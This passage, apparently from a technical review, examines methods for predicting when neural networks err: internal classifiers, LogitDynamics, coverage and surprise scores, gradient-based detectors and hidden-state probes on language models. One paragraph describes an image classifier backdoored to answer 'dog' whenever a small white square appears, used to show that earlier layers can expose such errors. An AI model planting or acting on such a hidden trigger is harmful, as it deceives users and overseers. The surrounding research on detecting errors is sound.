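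That figure overstates what anyone could recover, because six extra guesses will sometimes include the right answer by luck, and without the label no one can know which guess to trust. Kaya and colleagues tried stopping at the first internal classifier whose confidence passed a threshold, which at best raised accuracy from 58.6% to 60.4%.

A warning only requires knowing that the classifiers disagree, which is easier than knowing which one is right. Kaya and colleagues proposed a "confusion" score that adds up the distances between the final probabilities and those of each internal classifier:

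confusion(x) = Σᵢ ‖F_final(x) − Fᵢ(x)‖₁.

The distance ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute differences. If the final probabilities for three classes are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and an internal classifier gives 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, that classifier contributes 0.4 + 0.4 + 0 = 0.8 to the score. The score needs no training on errors.

On Tiny ImageNet, VGG-16 made 4,135 errors. Only 228 of them had a lower confusion score than the average correct prediction, while 980 had a higher softmax probability than the average correct prediction. With the threshold set at the average for correct predictions, confusion would therefore miss about 6% of the errors and softmax probability about 24%. But this comparison doesn't hold the number of false alarms equal, and Kaya and colleagues report no AUROC, so the size of the advantage is unclear.

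In their clearest example of a network reaching the correct answer in an earlier layer but not in its final output, they trained a VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 with a "backdoor", a hidden rule that makes it answer "dog" whenever a small white square appears in the corner of the image. On images with the square, the fourth internal classifier was right 87% of the time, the fifth 76%, the sixth 38% and the final layer 12%. Comparing layers would expose most of these errors, but ordinary mistakes don't necessarily arise in the same way.

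*DISSECTOR* (Wang, 2020) also used information from across layers to identify inputs that a network is likely to get wrong. It reached an average AUC of 0.89 and added only 3.3 to 5.8 milliseconds of running time.

### Class scores across the layers of a vision transformer

In *LogitDynamics*, Beigelman and Freiman (2026) combined the two approaches by fitting a class probe to each of a network's later layers and measuring how the leading classes change from one layer to the next. Their base model was ViT-Large, a vision transformer. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and passes them through a series of blocks, each of which updates a summary vector.

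Beigelman and Freiman attach a linear class probe to the summary vector in each of the last L blocks. From each probe and from the final classifier, they take the logit of the class that the base model predicts and the K highest logits among the other classes. This gives (L + 1)(K + 1) features, which would be 78 for example with L = 12 and K = 5.

Seven further features summarise how stable the ranking of classes is. One is the switch rate, the share of steps at which the leading class changes:

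SR(x) = (1/L) Σ 1[c_ℓ ≠ c_{ℓ+1}], summed over ℓ = 1, …, L.

Here c_ℓ is the leading class at position ℓ, position L + 1 is the final classifier, and the bracket is 1 if the class changes and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the leading classes at four probes are "fox", "dog", "fox" and "dog", and the final classifier predicts "dog". The leading class changes at three of the four steps, so the switch rate is 0.75.

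The "commitment depth" records how late the network settles on its final answer. In this example the leader stays the same from the fourth position onward, which gives (4 − 1)/4 = 0.75. The other five features are:

- the number of different classes that take the lead at any position;
- the share of positions led by the most frequent leader;
- the entropy of the leading classes across positions;
- the number of different classes that ever enter the top K;
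- the average overlap between the top-K sets of neighbouring positions, weighted by probability.

A linear classifier then predicts errors from all the features together. Beigelman and Freiman compared it with predictors based only on the outputs and with others that use raw activations. One of these, ACT-ViT, came from research on language models and applies a small transformer to the activations of all layers and tokens. The results are in AUCPR:

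| Error predictor | ImageNet | CIFAR-100 | Places365 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance (error rate) | 0.203 | 0.069 | 0.445 |
| Entropy of the output probabilities | 0.577 | 0.397 | 0.704 |
| Gap between the two highest logits | 0.547 | 0.420 | 0.673 |
| Linear classifier on the top-K output logits | 0.610 | 0.416 | 0.728 |
| Linear probe on raw activations | 0.542 | 0.305 | 0.574 |
| ACT-ViT | 0.539 | 0.174 | 0.572 |
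| LogitDynamics | 0.646 | 0.443 | 0.723 |

On ImageNet, LogitDynamics beats entropy, the best untrained score, by 0.069. A linear classifier trained on the output logits reaches 0.610, so almost half of that gain requires no internal information. The layers account for the remaining 0.036.

On Places365, a dataset of scene photographs, LogitDynamics is slightly worse than the classifier trained on output logits. On CIFAR-100, Beigelman and Freiman report a gain of 0.027 over that same classifier. The gap between the two highest logits is a slightly better baseline than the classifier there, so the gain over the best baseline is 0.023.

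Even that gain could be noise, because the CIFAR-100 test set held only about 100 errors and the error predictor learned from about 130. A linear classifier on the top logits can reproduce the gap between the highest two by giving the highest a weight of 1 and the second a weight of −1, yet the trained classifier scored lower than the gap itself. Fitting a predictor to so few errors can evidently produce differences of this size.

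### Raw activations and class scores

On all three datasets, the raw-activation probe scored below the entropy of the output probabilities. A linear rule on activations cannot compute how far the top class leads the runner-up, because those two classes change from image to image. LogitDynamics handles this in advance by converting the activations into class scores and putting the predicted class first, followed by its strongest competitors, whichever classes those are.

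The conversion requires more labels. On ImageNet, Beigelman and Freiman's procedure uses 34,000 labelled images to train the class probes and the remaining 6,375 to train the error predictor. The classifier on output logits has no class probes, so it can't benefit from the 34,000 class labels. The objection to Chen and colleagues' comparison therefore applies here too, because the gain of 0.036 on ImageNet reflects both the activations and the fresh labels.

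Beigelman and Freiman also trained each error predictor on one dataset and tested it on the other two. The raw-activation probe lost much of its accuracy, while LogitDynamics held up best. But for these tests they trained the class probes on labelled images from the new dataset, and only the small error predictor on top came from the old one. Anyone with those labels could run the base model on the same images, see which ones it gets wrong and train an error predictor for the new dataset directly. The result suggests that class competition relates to error in a similar way across datasets, but it doesn't show that the method works on a new dataset without labels.

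Adding the seven stability features in LogitDynamics lowered AUCPR by 0.011 on average when the training and test images came from the same dataset, and raised it by 0.016 when the datasets differed. The gain on ImageNet therefore seems to come mainly from the class scores in the later layers rather than from counting how often the leading class changes.

### Neuron coverage and surprise

Software engineers have studied a closely related problem called "test input prioritization". They try to rank a large set of unlabelled inputs so that people first label the ones a network gets wrong. Many of the scores they rank by use activations, but most are not learned from past errors.

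"Neuron coverage" is based on an idea from software testing, where a good set of tests runs as much of the code as possible. A simple version counts a neuron as covered if its activation exceeds a threshold, and gives priority to inputs that cover many neurons. Other versions look for activations outside their range in training.

"Surprise adequacy" measures how unusual an input's activations are compared with those of the training examples. The distance-based version finds the nearest training example in the predicted class, then divides the distance to that example by the distance from that example to its nearest neighbour in another class. If the two distances are 3 and 6, the score is 0.5. A higher score means the input lies further from its predicted class, relative to the distance between the classes.

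Weiss and Tonella (2022), in *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization*, compared 39 methods on three image datasets and one set of film reviews. Training can produce quite different networks from the same data, so they trained 100 for each dataset. Their measure was the average percentage of faults detected, or APFD. For N inputs of which M are errors, with the i-th error at position TFᵢ in the ranking,

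APFD = 1 − (TF₁ + … + TF_M)/(NM) + 1/(2N).

A random order gives an APFD of about 50%. APFD depends on the error rate r, but it can be converted to the more familiar AUROC, which equals (APFD − r/2)/(1 − r).

In Weiss and Tonella's published table, the top softmax probability beat every coverage and surprise measure on both ordinary and corrupted inputs. On ordinary CIFAR-10 images, it scored 71%, while the best surprise measure, the distance-based one, scored 61% (AUROCs of about 0.80 and 0.66). The distance-based measure also took about 19 minutes to rank the images, compared with three seconds for the softmax probability. Most coverage measures did about as well as a random order. The surprise measures did as well as the softmax probability only when Weiss and Tonella used the rankings to choose new images for retraining the network.

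These results sometimes reflect a badly chosen formula rather than uninformative activations. On the film reviews, the simplest coverage measure scored 27%, far worse than chance. The network made more errors on the reviews that activated fewer neurons, the opposite of what the method assumes. The measure's AUROC was about 0.22, so reversing the order would have given 0.78, the same as the softmax probability. A predictor trained on even a modest number of errors would have learned the correct order.

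### Distances to the training images

*When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared a new method, DuFP, with 23 others on four image classifiers and two text classifiers. Its results for the older methods agree with Weiss and Tonella's. Coverage and surprise were mostly close to chance, and the simple softmax scores did better on average than most of the elaborate methods designed to replace them.

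However, the comparison somewhat disadvantages surprise as a measure. Li and colleagues divided the range of surprise into intervals and chose inputs that covered as many intervals as possible, instead of ranking inputs by surprise. This favours variety over high surprise. On handwritten digits, Weiss and Tonella found that the distance-based measure scored 92% when they used it directly and roughly 65% with the interval method.

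DuFP uses the activations of the penultimate layer. For each class c, it measures the distance r_c from the input to its k-th nearest training example of that class, where k is a fixed share of the class. A short distance means that many examples of the class lie close by. With classes of equal size, the method's "ambiguity" score is

(r_predicted / r_rival)ᵈ,

where d is the number of activations and the rival is the most likely of the other classes. If a network predicts "horse" but the distance is 1.2 for horses and 1.0 for deer, the ratio is above 1 and the prediction is suspect. An "atypicality" score grows with r_predicted alone, so it also catches inputs that are far from every class. DuFP puts both on a common scale and takes a weighted average, usually 80% ambiguity and 20% atypicality.

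DuFP beat the softmax scores in all 18 combinations of classifier and test condition. The APFD figures on ordinary test data convert to these AUROCs:

| Dataset | Top softmax probability | DuFP |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| ImageNet-100 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| AG News (text) | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| DBpedia (text) | 0.91 | 0.96 |

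This is better evidence that the activations are useful than the earlier comparisons in one respect, because DuFP's advantage doesn't depend on a large new set of class labels. DuFP uses the base model's own training images and labels. Li and colleagues needed held-out labels only to choose a few settings, such as the weight between the two scores.

The baseline is weaker, though, because none of the softmax scores is trained on errors. On ImageNet, Beigelman and Freiman improved AUCPR by 0.033 over the best untrained score just by fitting a linear classifier to the output logits, so DuFP's advantage might be smaller against a trained predictor that uses only the outputs. DuFP also needs the whole training set to be available, and it took between 11 seconds and 19 minutes to rank a test set, compared with less than a tenth of a second for the softmax scores.

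When Li and colleagues varied the weight between the two scores, ambiguity provided most of the benefit and atypicality made a smaller contribution. DuFP and LogitDynamics therefore both use activations to measure how far the predicted class stands above the closest alternative, though they do so in different ways. Neuron counts and general measures of unusualness do not include that comparison.

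### Unfamiliar conditions

DuFP's advantage over the top softmax probability mostly didn't grow when the images or texts were corrupted by blur, noise or typing errors. DuFP gained between 0.5 and 4.9 points of APFD on ordinary data and between 0.6 and 2.4 points on corrupted data. If activations add most on unfamiliar inputs, the gain should be larger on corrupted data. The higher error rate on corrupted data compresses differences in APFD, which may hide some of the benefit.

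Adversarial inputs, which an attacker has altered to cause an error, gave a different result. On Fashion-MNIST and SVHN, the score for the top softmax probability fell to about 50%, while DuFP scored about 66%. A simple neuron-coverage measure did better still on SVHN, at 69%. Yet Weiss and Tonella had left such inputs out of their study because they expected them to favour softmax scores. They reasoned that an attack that changes an image as little as possible tends to stop as soon as the wrong class is narrowly ahead, which leaves a low top probability. Li and colleagues used a mixture of five attacks on images. Some attacks continue until the network is confident in the wrong answer, so the choice of attack can determine which kind of predictor scores higher.

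The probes also showed no extra benefit on unfamiliar images in Chen and colleagues' mixed test set. With noisy labels for both models, the boosted probes beat the boosted output-only predictor by 0.07 when the set included CIFAR-100 images and by 0.08 when it didn't. With clean labels, the probes had no advantage on either set.

These findings seem to conflict with the large grouping loss that Perez-Lebel and colleagues found on paintings and toys, probably because the methods used different data. Perez-Lebel and colleagues trained their decision trees on some of the unfamiliar images and tested them on the rest. Chen and colleagues trained their predictor only on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, and DuFP compares every input with the original training set. Activations may well contain extra information about errors under new conditions, but a predictor probably has to be trained on examples from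 those conditions to use it.

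## Experiments with gradients as the error signal

Some error predictors use the base model's gradients, which measure how the loss would change if the model's weights changed slightly. A large gradient suggests that the model would have to change a lot to fit an answer, so the answer may be wrong. At the last layer, however, the gradient's size depends only on the output probabilities and the size of the activations. The best evidence that gradients improve on a predictor trained only on the model's outputs comes from object detectors, where the gain was small but consistent.

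### Computing a gradient without the true label

During training, the loss compares the output with the true label. Nobody has the true label when the model is in use, so these methods treat the model's own prediction as if it were true:

1. Run the base model on the input and take the class it predicts.
2. Compute the loss with that class as the target. With cross-entropy, the loss is −log p_ŷ, where p_ŷ is the probability of the predicted class ŷ.
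3. Backpropagate, which means working backwards from the output to find the gradient for each layer's weights. Leave the weights unchanged.
4. Summarise each layer's gradient, usually by its L1 norm (the sum of the absolute values) or its L2 norm (the square root of the sum of squares).
5. Train a small classifier on these numbers to predict errors.

*Classification Uncertainty of Deep Neural Networks Based on Gradient Information* (Oberdiek, Rottmann and Gottschalk, 2018) describes a large gradient as "re-learning-stress", because the network would have to relearn a lot if its prediction were true.

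### The last layer

Let h be the activations that enter the last layer, z = Wh + b the logits and p the softmax probabilities. Let e be the one-hot vector of the predicted class, with a 1 for that class and 0 for the others. The loss is

L = −log p_ŷ = −z_ŷ + log Σ exp(z_k).

Its derivative with respect to the logit z_k is p_k − e_k. Changing the weight W_kj changes z_k in proportion to h_j, so the derivative with respect to that weight is (p_k − e_k)h_j. For the whole matrix, this gives

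∂L/∂W = (p − e)hᵀ, with L2 norm ‖p − e‖ · ‖h‖.

Suppose p = (0.9, 0.1). Then p − e = (−0.1, 0.1), which has a norm of 0.141. The gradient norm is 1.41 if the activations have a norm of 10, and 2.83 if they have a norm of 20.

The first factor comes from the output probabilities, so the only new information is the size of the activations. The norm discards the direction of h, which a probe on the activations could use.

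Confident errors remain hard to detect from the gradient norm. If the model gives a wrong class a probability of 0.99, ‖p − e‖ falls to 0.014. Even with an activation norm of 20, the gradient norm is only 0.28, compared with 1.41 for a prediction with probability 0.9 and an activation norm of 10.

The size of the activations can still be useful, as experiments on a related task show. Huang, Geng and Li (2021), in *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild*, tried to distinguish ImageNet photographs from images of unfamiliar kinds. They used a target that gives every class the same probability, so a confident output produces a large gradient. The norm of the last-layer gradient is again the product of an activation factor and an output factor. The activation factor alone had an AUROC of 0.75, the output factor alone 0.82, and their product 0.86.

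But the product can be computed without gradients. In *How Useful are Gradients for OOD Detection Really?*, Igoe, Chung and colleagues (2022) multiplied the same activation norm by another output score, log Σ exp(z_k), and reached 0.88. On smaller image datasets, simple output scores beat every gradient score they tried.

The predicted class was a worse target than equal probabilities in Huang and colleagues' experiments. One likely reason is that familiar images tend to have larger activations but a smaller p − e, so the two factors partly cancel.

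### Earlier layers

For an earlier fully connected layer ℓ, the gradient is δ_ℓ hᵀ, where h now stands for the activations entering that layer. The vector δ_ℓ measures how much the loss would change if the layer's outputs before the nonlinear function changed. Backpropagation computes δ_ℓ by starting with p − e at the last layer and multiplying by the weights and the slopes of the nonlinear functions on the way back.

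Two inputs can have the same output probabilities but different gradients in earlier layers, because these gradients also depend on the size of each layer's activations and how strongly a change in that layer would affect the prediction. But p − e still scales all of them, so a confident error tends to produce small gradients throughout the network. A predictor that receives gradients from several layers can partly correct for this by comparing them.

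The activations and the frozen weights determine the gradients, so the gradients can only make information already in the activations easier for a small predictor to use.

*Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models* (2024) found that, in generative image models, gradient norms differed by orders of magnitude between layers and were only weakly correlated. A single norm over the whole network would therefore mostly reflect the layers with the largest gradients, which is a reason to give the predictor each layer's norm separately.

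### Early experiments on image classifiers

Oberdiek and colleagues trained ten small convolutional networks on handwritten digits from EMNIST, each with its own split of 60,000 training, 20,000 validation and 200,000 test images. They summarised the gradients with statistics such as norms, minimums and maximums. For detecting misclassified digits, the L2 norm and the top softmax probability each had an AUROC of 0.978, and entropy had 0.977.

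They then trained classifiers on entropy together with gradient features from every layer. Plain logistic regression reached only 0.948. Adding a penalty that pushes unhelpful weights towards zero raised this to about 0.978, so the low score probably came from overfitting. Even with the penalty, using the gradients barely improved on entropy alone.

Features from early layers did not help logistic regression, but they did help a small neural network with 15 hidden units. Oberdiek and colleagues concluded that only a nonlinear classifier could use the information in those layers. Yet the network's AUROC was 0.946, below that of the plain softmax probability, so its use of early layers did not give it an advantage over the outputs. (They also report AUCPR, but their figure for entropy on misclassified digits is 96% in two tables and 36% in another.)

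The same network did badly on a mixture of letters, photographs and noise, with an AUROC of 0.81 compared with 0.96 for entropy. Training on examples from the new conditions helped a lot, as it had with activations. Adding 200 images each of uniform noise, CIFAR-10 photographs and handwritten characters from other alphabets to the training set raised the network's AUROC to 0.97. It reached 0.949 on letters in printed fonts, which were still absent from the training set, just below entropy at 0.954.

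*GraN* (Lust and Condurache, 2020) adds a step intended to make the gradients of wrong predictions larger. It takes the predicted class from the original image but computes the loss on a slightly blurred copy. If a two-class network's probabilities change from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.4, 0.6) after blurring, ‖p − e‖ rises from 0.14 to 0.85. Logistic regression then predicts errors from the L1 norm of each layer's gradient.

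They compared GraN with LID, a method that measures how an input's activations lie relative to those of 100 training images. The AUROCs for ordinary misclassifications were:

| Dataset | Base model's accuracy | LID | GraN |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 96.9% | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| CIFAR-10 | 87.5% | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 90.3% | 0.83 | 0.92 |

GraN was also much cheaper. On CIFAR-10, it took 0.5% of LID's computing time and added only 35 parameters.

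Lust and Condurache did not compare GraN with the softmax probability. In other studies, this simple score has reached AUROCs between 0.80 and 0.93 on CIFAR-10 with different classifiers, so GraN's 0.89 doesn't establish that it performs better. Lust and Condurache found that blurring the input improved GraN, but that improvement may not depend on access to the network's internals, because a predictor that uses only outputs could also run the classifier on the blurred copy and compare the two sets of probabilities.

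### Object detectors

Riedlinger, Rottmann and colleagues (2021) tested gradients together with a trained output-only predictor in *Gradient-Based Quantification of Epistemic Uncertainty for Deep Object Detectors*. An object detector draws boxes around objects and gives each box a class and a score. The error predictor has to identify false boxes, which are those that don't match a real object closely enough.

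A detector produces many boxes for one image, so a loss with one box as the only correct answer would penalise the correct boxes around other objects. Riedlinger and colleagues therefore included in the loss only boxes that seemed to indicate the same object. For YOLOv3, a widely used detector, they computed separate gradients for the location, score and class parts of the loss in each of the last two layers. They summarised each of the six gradients with six statistics, which gives 36 features per box.

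Their output baseline came from Schubert, Kahl and Rottmann (2020), in *MetaDetect*. Detectors usually propose several overlapping boxes for an object and discard all but one, and MetaDetect computes features from the discarded boxes. Another baseline, Monte Carlo dropout, ran the network 30 times with different units switched off at random and measured how much the outputs varied. Riedlinger and colleagues trained a gradient-boosting classifier on each set of features, always testing it on images left out of its training. The AUROCs for YOLOv3 on three collections of photographs were:

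| Features | Pascal VOC | COCO | KITTI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector's score | 0.8977 | 0.8382 | 0.9653 |
| Output features | 0.9443 | 0.8716 | 0.9823 |
| Gradients | 0.9457 | 0.8807 | 0.9804 |
| Output features and gradients | 0.9521 | 0.8862 | 0.9850 |
| Output features and dropout | 0.9609 | 0.9088 | 0.9837 |
| Output features, dropout and gradients | 0.9652 | 0.9157 | 0.9859 |

Adding gradients to the output features raised AUROC by 0.003 to 0.015, or by 0.002 to 0.007 when dropout was also included. Most of the improvement over the detector's score came from training on the output features, but the gain from gradients appeared on all three datasets and was several times larger than the variation between repeated cross-validation runs.

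This is a better test of added value than the experiments with class probes on image classifiers, because all the trained predictors learned from the same labels. But Riedlinger and colleagues did not include raw activations, so a probe on the same layers might have given a similar gain.

The improvement could matter for detecting pedestrians in KITTI, a dataset of street scenes. When the detector was allowed to miss at most 50 of the 1,152 pedestrians, using its score to select boxes produced about 1,200 false boxes. Using gradients or dropout cut this to 600–700, and combining gradients, dropout and the output features cut it to about 450.

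### Grad Detect on language models

In *Grad Detect*, Kamat, Blake and Werness (2026) used gradients to detect errors in language models' answers to factual questions. They compared the direction of each gradient with typical directions for right and wrong answers, instead of measuring its size. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), a survey, describes an earlier, related detector, a small classifier trained on gradients and embeddings, the vectors that represent text.

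Grad Detect works as follows:

1. Let the base model answer each question, always choosing the most likely next token. Use another language model to grade the answer as correct, incorrect or not answered.
2. Put a fixed reply, "Sure" or "Unfortunately", after the question. Compute the loss on that reply and backpropagate, keeping the gradient of one weight matrix in each layer.
3. On half of the questions, average the gradients for each of the three grades. These averages are the reference gradients.
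4. For each remaining question, compute the cosine similarity between its gradient and each reference gradient. This is 1 when the two point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles, whatever their lengths.
5. Train a small transformer on the similarities from all layers to predict the grade. A model with 30 layers would give 90 numbers per question, three for each layer.

The gradient does not depend on the answer the model gives, so the predictor can learn which questions the model tends to get wrong, but it can't tell a right answer from a wrong one to the same question. This didn't matter in the experiments because each model always gave the same answer to a question, but it would matter for a model that samples its answers.

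Kamat and colleagues tested 11 models with 1 billion to 12 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5, Falcon3, Gemma-3 and SmolLM3 families. They used questions from four datasets: TriviaQA, SciQ (science exams), PopQA (lesser-known subjects) and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions). On sets with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, Grad Detect distinguished the two with an accuracy of 71–78% and an AUROC of 0.78–0.86. It distinguished answers from failures to answer with an accuracy of 94–99%.

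On TriviaQA, the AUROCs for detecting wrong answers ranged as follows across the 11 models:

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Asking the model whether it is right | 0.52–0.57 |
| Agreement among 5 sampled answers | 0.61–0.68 |
| Probe on the last layer's hidden state | 0.69–0.77 |
| Top softmax probability | 0.73–0.79 |
| Semantic entropy (spread of meanings among 10 answers) | 0.74–0.81 |
| Grad Detect, last five layers | 0.80–0.85 |
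| Grad Detect, all layers | 0.81–0.86 |

Grad Detect beat semantic entropy by 0.05–0.07 on every model. Its accuracy was about 3 to 6 percentage points higher according to the published figures, but 10 to 12 points higher according to the accompanying text.

### The strength of the baselines

These baselines are too weak to show that gradients add information about errors beyond what the outputs or activations contain. The output scores required no training on errors, while Grad Detect was trained on labelled answers. Kamat and colleagues did not train a predictor on the output probabilities or combine those probabilities with gradients.

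The activation baseline used only the last layer, and it performed worse than the top softmax probability on all 11 models, although the text states that it performed better. *LUMOS* fits a probe to every layer and keeps the best one. An even closer comparison would use the same small transformer as Grad Detect, but with activations from all layers as input. A gradient's direction depends partly on the direction of the activations, so this predictor might recover much of the same information.

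*Grad Detect* describes using half of the data for the reference gradients and the other half for training the predictor, but it does not mention a separate test set. If the reported scores include questions used for training, they are too high.

Kamat and colleagues attribute more than 97% of the useful gradient signal to the last five layers. They calculate this by dividing the accuracy using only those layers by the accuracy using all layers, but random guessing would get 50% accuracy on this task, about two-thirds of the full method's 75%. The first five layers also retained 96–97% of the accuracy, but an early layer's gradient depends on all the layers after it, so this doesn't mean that the model has already encoded its errors in those early layers.

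### Gradients for confident errors

Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed (2026), in *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations*, tried to detect errors that a language model makes confidently and repeatedly. They use the model's own answer as the target but restrict the loss to the main name in it, such as "Christopher Nolan". They compute the last block's gradient twice, once normally (g) and once after adding random noise to the input's embeddings (g′). The error score is

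‖g‖ · (1 − cosine similarity of g and g′).

They hypothesise that many related features support a well-learned fact, while a memorised mistake depends on a few and is more sensitive to small changes. They report that the method outperformed baselines that used entropy or internal representations.

The mathematical argument assumes that g is zero for a confident answer, but the score would then be zero as well. In practice g is small but not zero, so the method works only if the noise changes g's direction enough to compensate for its small size. *CrossHallu* (2026), which combines gradients with several other signals, found that summarizing the gradients by their maximum generally separated right from wrong answers better than using their minimum.

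### The cost of a backward pass

A full backward pass takes roughly as long as a forward pass. For Qwen2.5-3B on an A100 graphics processor, Kamat and colleagues report 45 milliseconds for the forward pass, 38 for the backward pass and 9 for computing the similarities and running the predictor, for a total of 92. Using only the last five layers reduced the total to 68 milliseconds. Reading the softmax probability took 2 milliseconds beyond the forward pass, while semantic entropy took 450 milliseconds in total.

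Those figures may leave out some of the work. Kamat and colleagues also report that processing 1,000 questions with a model of this size took two to four hours on the same type of processor, or 7 to 14 seconds per question.

Gradients are most attractive as a replacement for repeated sampling. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) reports that a gradient norm took 46 to 107 times less computing time than sampling-based methods on TruthfulQA, not counting the time to generate the original answer. The reduction is smaller for object detectors because each bounding box needs its own gradient. Riedlinger and colleagues estimated that gradients for the last two layers require about as many operations as Monte Carlo dropout, but dropout can run its random versions of the network in parallel.

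## Experiments on language models that read correctness from hidden states

Simple classifiers on a language model's hidden states can predict its errors well, with AUROCs mostly between about 0.7 and 0.95 in the main experiments, depending on the task, layer and token. But a classifier can score highly just by recognising the kinds of questions that the model often gets wrong. Also, most of these studies compare the classifiers with scores computed from the model's outputs that were not trained to predict errors.

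### Grading answers and choosing a hidden state

A language model's answer, unlike an image classifier's, can be correct in many forms, so researchers need a grader to produce the error labels. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026) graded programs with unit tests, which run the code and check its results. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used another language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to judge answers to mathematics and logic problems. *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition* (Sharma, Sayem and Ibrahim, 2026) used a method that takes less computation, measuring how closely an answer resembles the reference answers in wording or meaning.

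The probe learns to predict the grader's verdicts, including the wrong ones. For example, if a grader marks long but correct answers as wrong because they share few words with the reference answer, a probe can raise its AUROC by detecting long answers.

The researcher also has to choose which hidden states to use. A model with 32 layers computes 1,600 of them while writing a 50-token answer, and a simple probe uses just one. Each hidden state depends only on the tokens up to that point. A hidden state from the end of the question can indicate how hard the question is for the model, but if the model samples its answer, that state can't indicate which answer will be sampled. A hidden state from the answer can reflect both the question's difficulty and what the model has written so far.

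### Before the answer

Predicting an error as soon as the model has read the question could save the computation needed to generate a bad answer. Kadavath and colleagues introduced an early predictor of this kind in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). They trained an extra output on a language model to estimate the probability that the model knows the answer, which they called P(IK), for "I know".

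That work used proprietary models and came without code. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, tested a similar idea on six open models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters. They recorded the hidden state h at the last token of each question, let the model answer, and graded the answer. They then averaged the hidden states for the questions the model got right (μ_right) and for those it got wrong (μ_wrong). The probe is the direction from one average to the other:

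w = μ_right − μ_wrong

score(h) = (h − m) · w / ‖w‖,

where m is the midpoint between the averages. With only two activations per hidden state, the averages might be (3, 1) and (1, 1). Then w = (2, 0) and m = (2, 1), and a question with the hidden state (2.5, 4) scores 0.5. A positive score places it on the side of the questions that the model answers correctly.

To choose a layer, they set aside 10,000 questions from TriviaQA, a large collection of trivia questions, and tested every second layer of the small models and every fourth layer of the large ones. The AUROC was low in the early layers and levelled off around the middle of each network, and the best layer was usually between the middle and the end. Finding the direction with 2,560 questions gave the same performance as using the full training set of 48,540.

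They used two baselines. In one, the model stated its confidence as a percentage. The other was an external predictor, a logistic regression on a numerical representation of the question from a separate OpenAI embedding model. The AUROCs on new TriviaQA questions were:

| Base model | Stated confidence | Question embedding | Direction in hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.502 | 0.852 | 0.804 |
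| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.580 | 0.759 | 0.826 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.643 | 0.807 | 0.758 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 0.619 | 0.790 | 0.735 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.570 | 0.846 | 0.796 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.515 | 0.789 | 0.734 |

For five of the six models, the question's text predicted errors better than the model's own hidden state did. The comparison slightly disadvantages the hidden states, because it used the difference between two averages for them and logistic regression for the text. Logistic regression can adjust the weight of each input to separate right from wrong answers, so using it on the same hidden states might have closed the gap of about 0.05.

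The hidden states did have an advantage when the test questions differed from the training questions. On questions about which country a city is in, the direction learned from TriviaQA reached 0.73 to 0.88, compared with 0.66 to 0.71 for the question embedding. The same direction was close to chance on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

Two results make it less clear that the direction represents correctness. Some models sometimes replied "I don't know", which Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues counted as an error. These replies had some of the lowest scores, so part of the probe's measured performance comes from predicting failures that are obvious from the reply. When Mistral 7B gave people's years of birth, its highest-scoring correct answers included those for Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein. The direction may therefore partly measure how famous the subject is, which another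 model could also estimate from the question.

### Code correctness and prompt length

Di Cicco tested whether a model's hidden state could predict the correctness of a program before the model had written any of it. The model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, attempted 444 programming problems from LiveCodeBench, and 40% of its first attempts passed the unit tests. The probe was a logistic regression on the hidden state at the last token of the prompt.

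Di Cicco divided the tasks at random into 80% for training and 20% for testing, and chose the layer using only the training tasks, because choosing the layer with the best test score would have inflated the result. Over 50 repetitions of this process, the average AUROC was 0.881. The choice among the last eight of the model's 36 layers made almost no difference.

Longer prompts might describe harder tasks, so the probe could have learned to measure length. To test this, Di Cicco fitted a straight line for each activation h_j as a function of the number of tokens n in the prompt, and kept only what the line did not explain:

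r_j = h_j − (a_j + b_j n).

Residualising fits a line, a_j + b_j × prompt length, to each activation and gives the probe only the difference between the activation and the line's prediction. If a_j = 1, b_j = 0.01 and a 300-token prompt has an activation of 4.5, the line predicts 4 and the probe receives 0.5. The probe's AUROC fell only to 0.842, while a predictor that used length alone reached 0.657. Three nonlinear models based on length did no better than the linear one, so a curved relationship with length probably doesn't explain the probe's remaining performance.

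Task difficulty is a more serious alternative explanation. LiveCodeBench labels its tasks easy, medium or hard, but Di Cicco did not use these labels as a baseline. Suppose a model solves 85% of easy tasks, 30% of medium tasks and 5% of hard ones, and that the three levels are equally common. The overall pass rate would be 40%, as in the experiment, and the labels alone would have an AUROC of about 0.87. The real pass rates may be less extreme, but the example shows that a score of 0.88 doesn't require information about the program the model is going to write.

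The model could write at most 1,024 tokens in each attempt, so it was likely to fail tasks that needed a longer solution. A probe could also predict some of those failures by estimating the length of the solution. Removing the effect of prompt length would not prevent this.

### Supplied statements and the model's own answers

*The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) introduced SAPLMA, an influential early probe for true and false statements. It is a small classifier trained on a language model's activations as the model reads statements labelled true or false. *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection* (2025) groups SAPLMA with other supervised probes, separate from methods that look for a truth direction without labels.

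Judging whether supplied statements are true is a different task from predicting the model's own errors. A probe might learn to distinguish "Canberra is the capital of Australia" from "Sydney is the capital of Australia" by their activations, but if the model always answers "Canberra" when asked, the false statement is not one of its errors. Many supplied falsehoods are statements the model would never produce, so a probe could do well on supplied statements by measuring how improbable they are under the model. That probe could then fail on the model's confident mistakes, because the model assigns them high probability.

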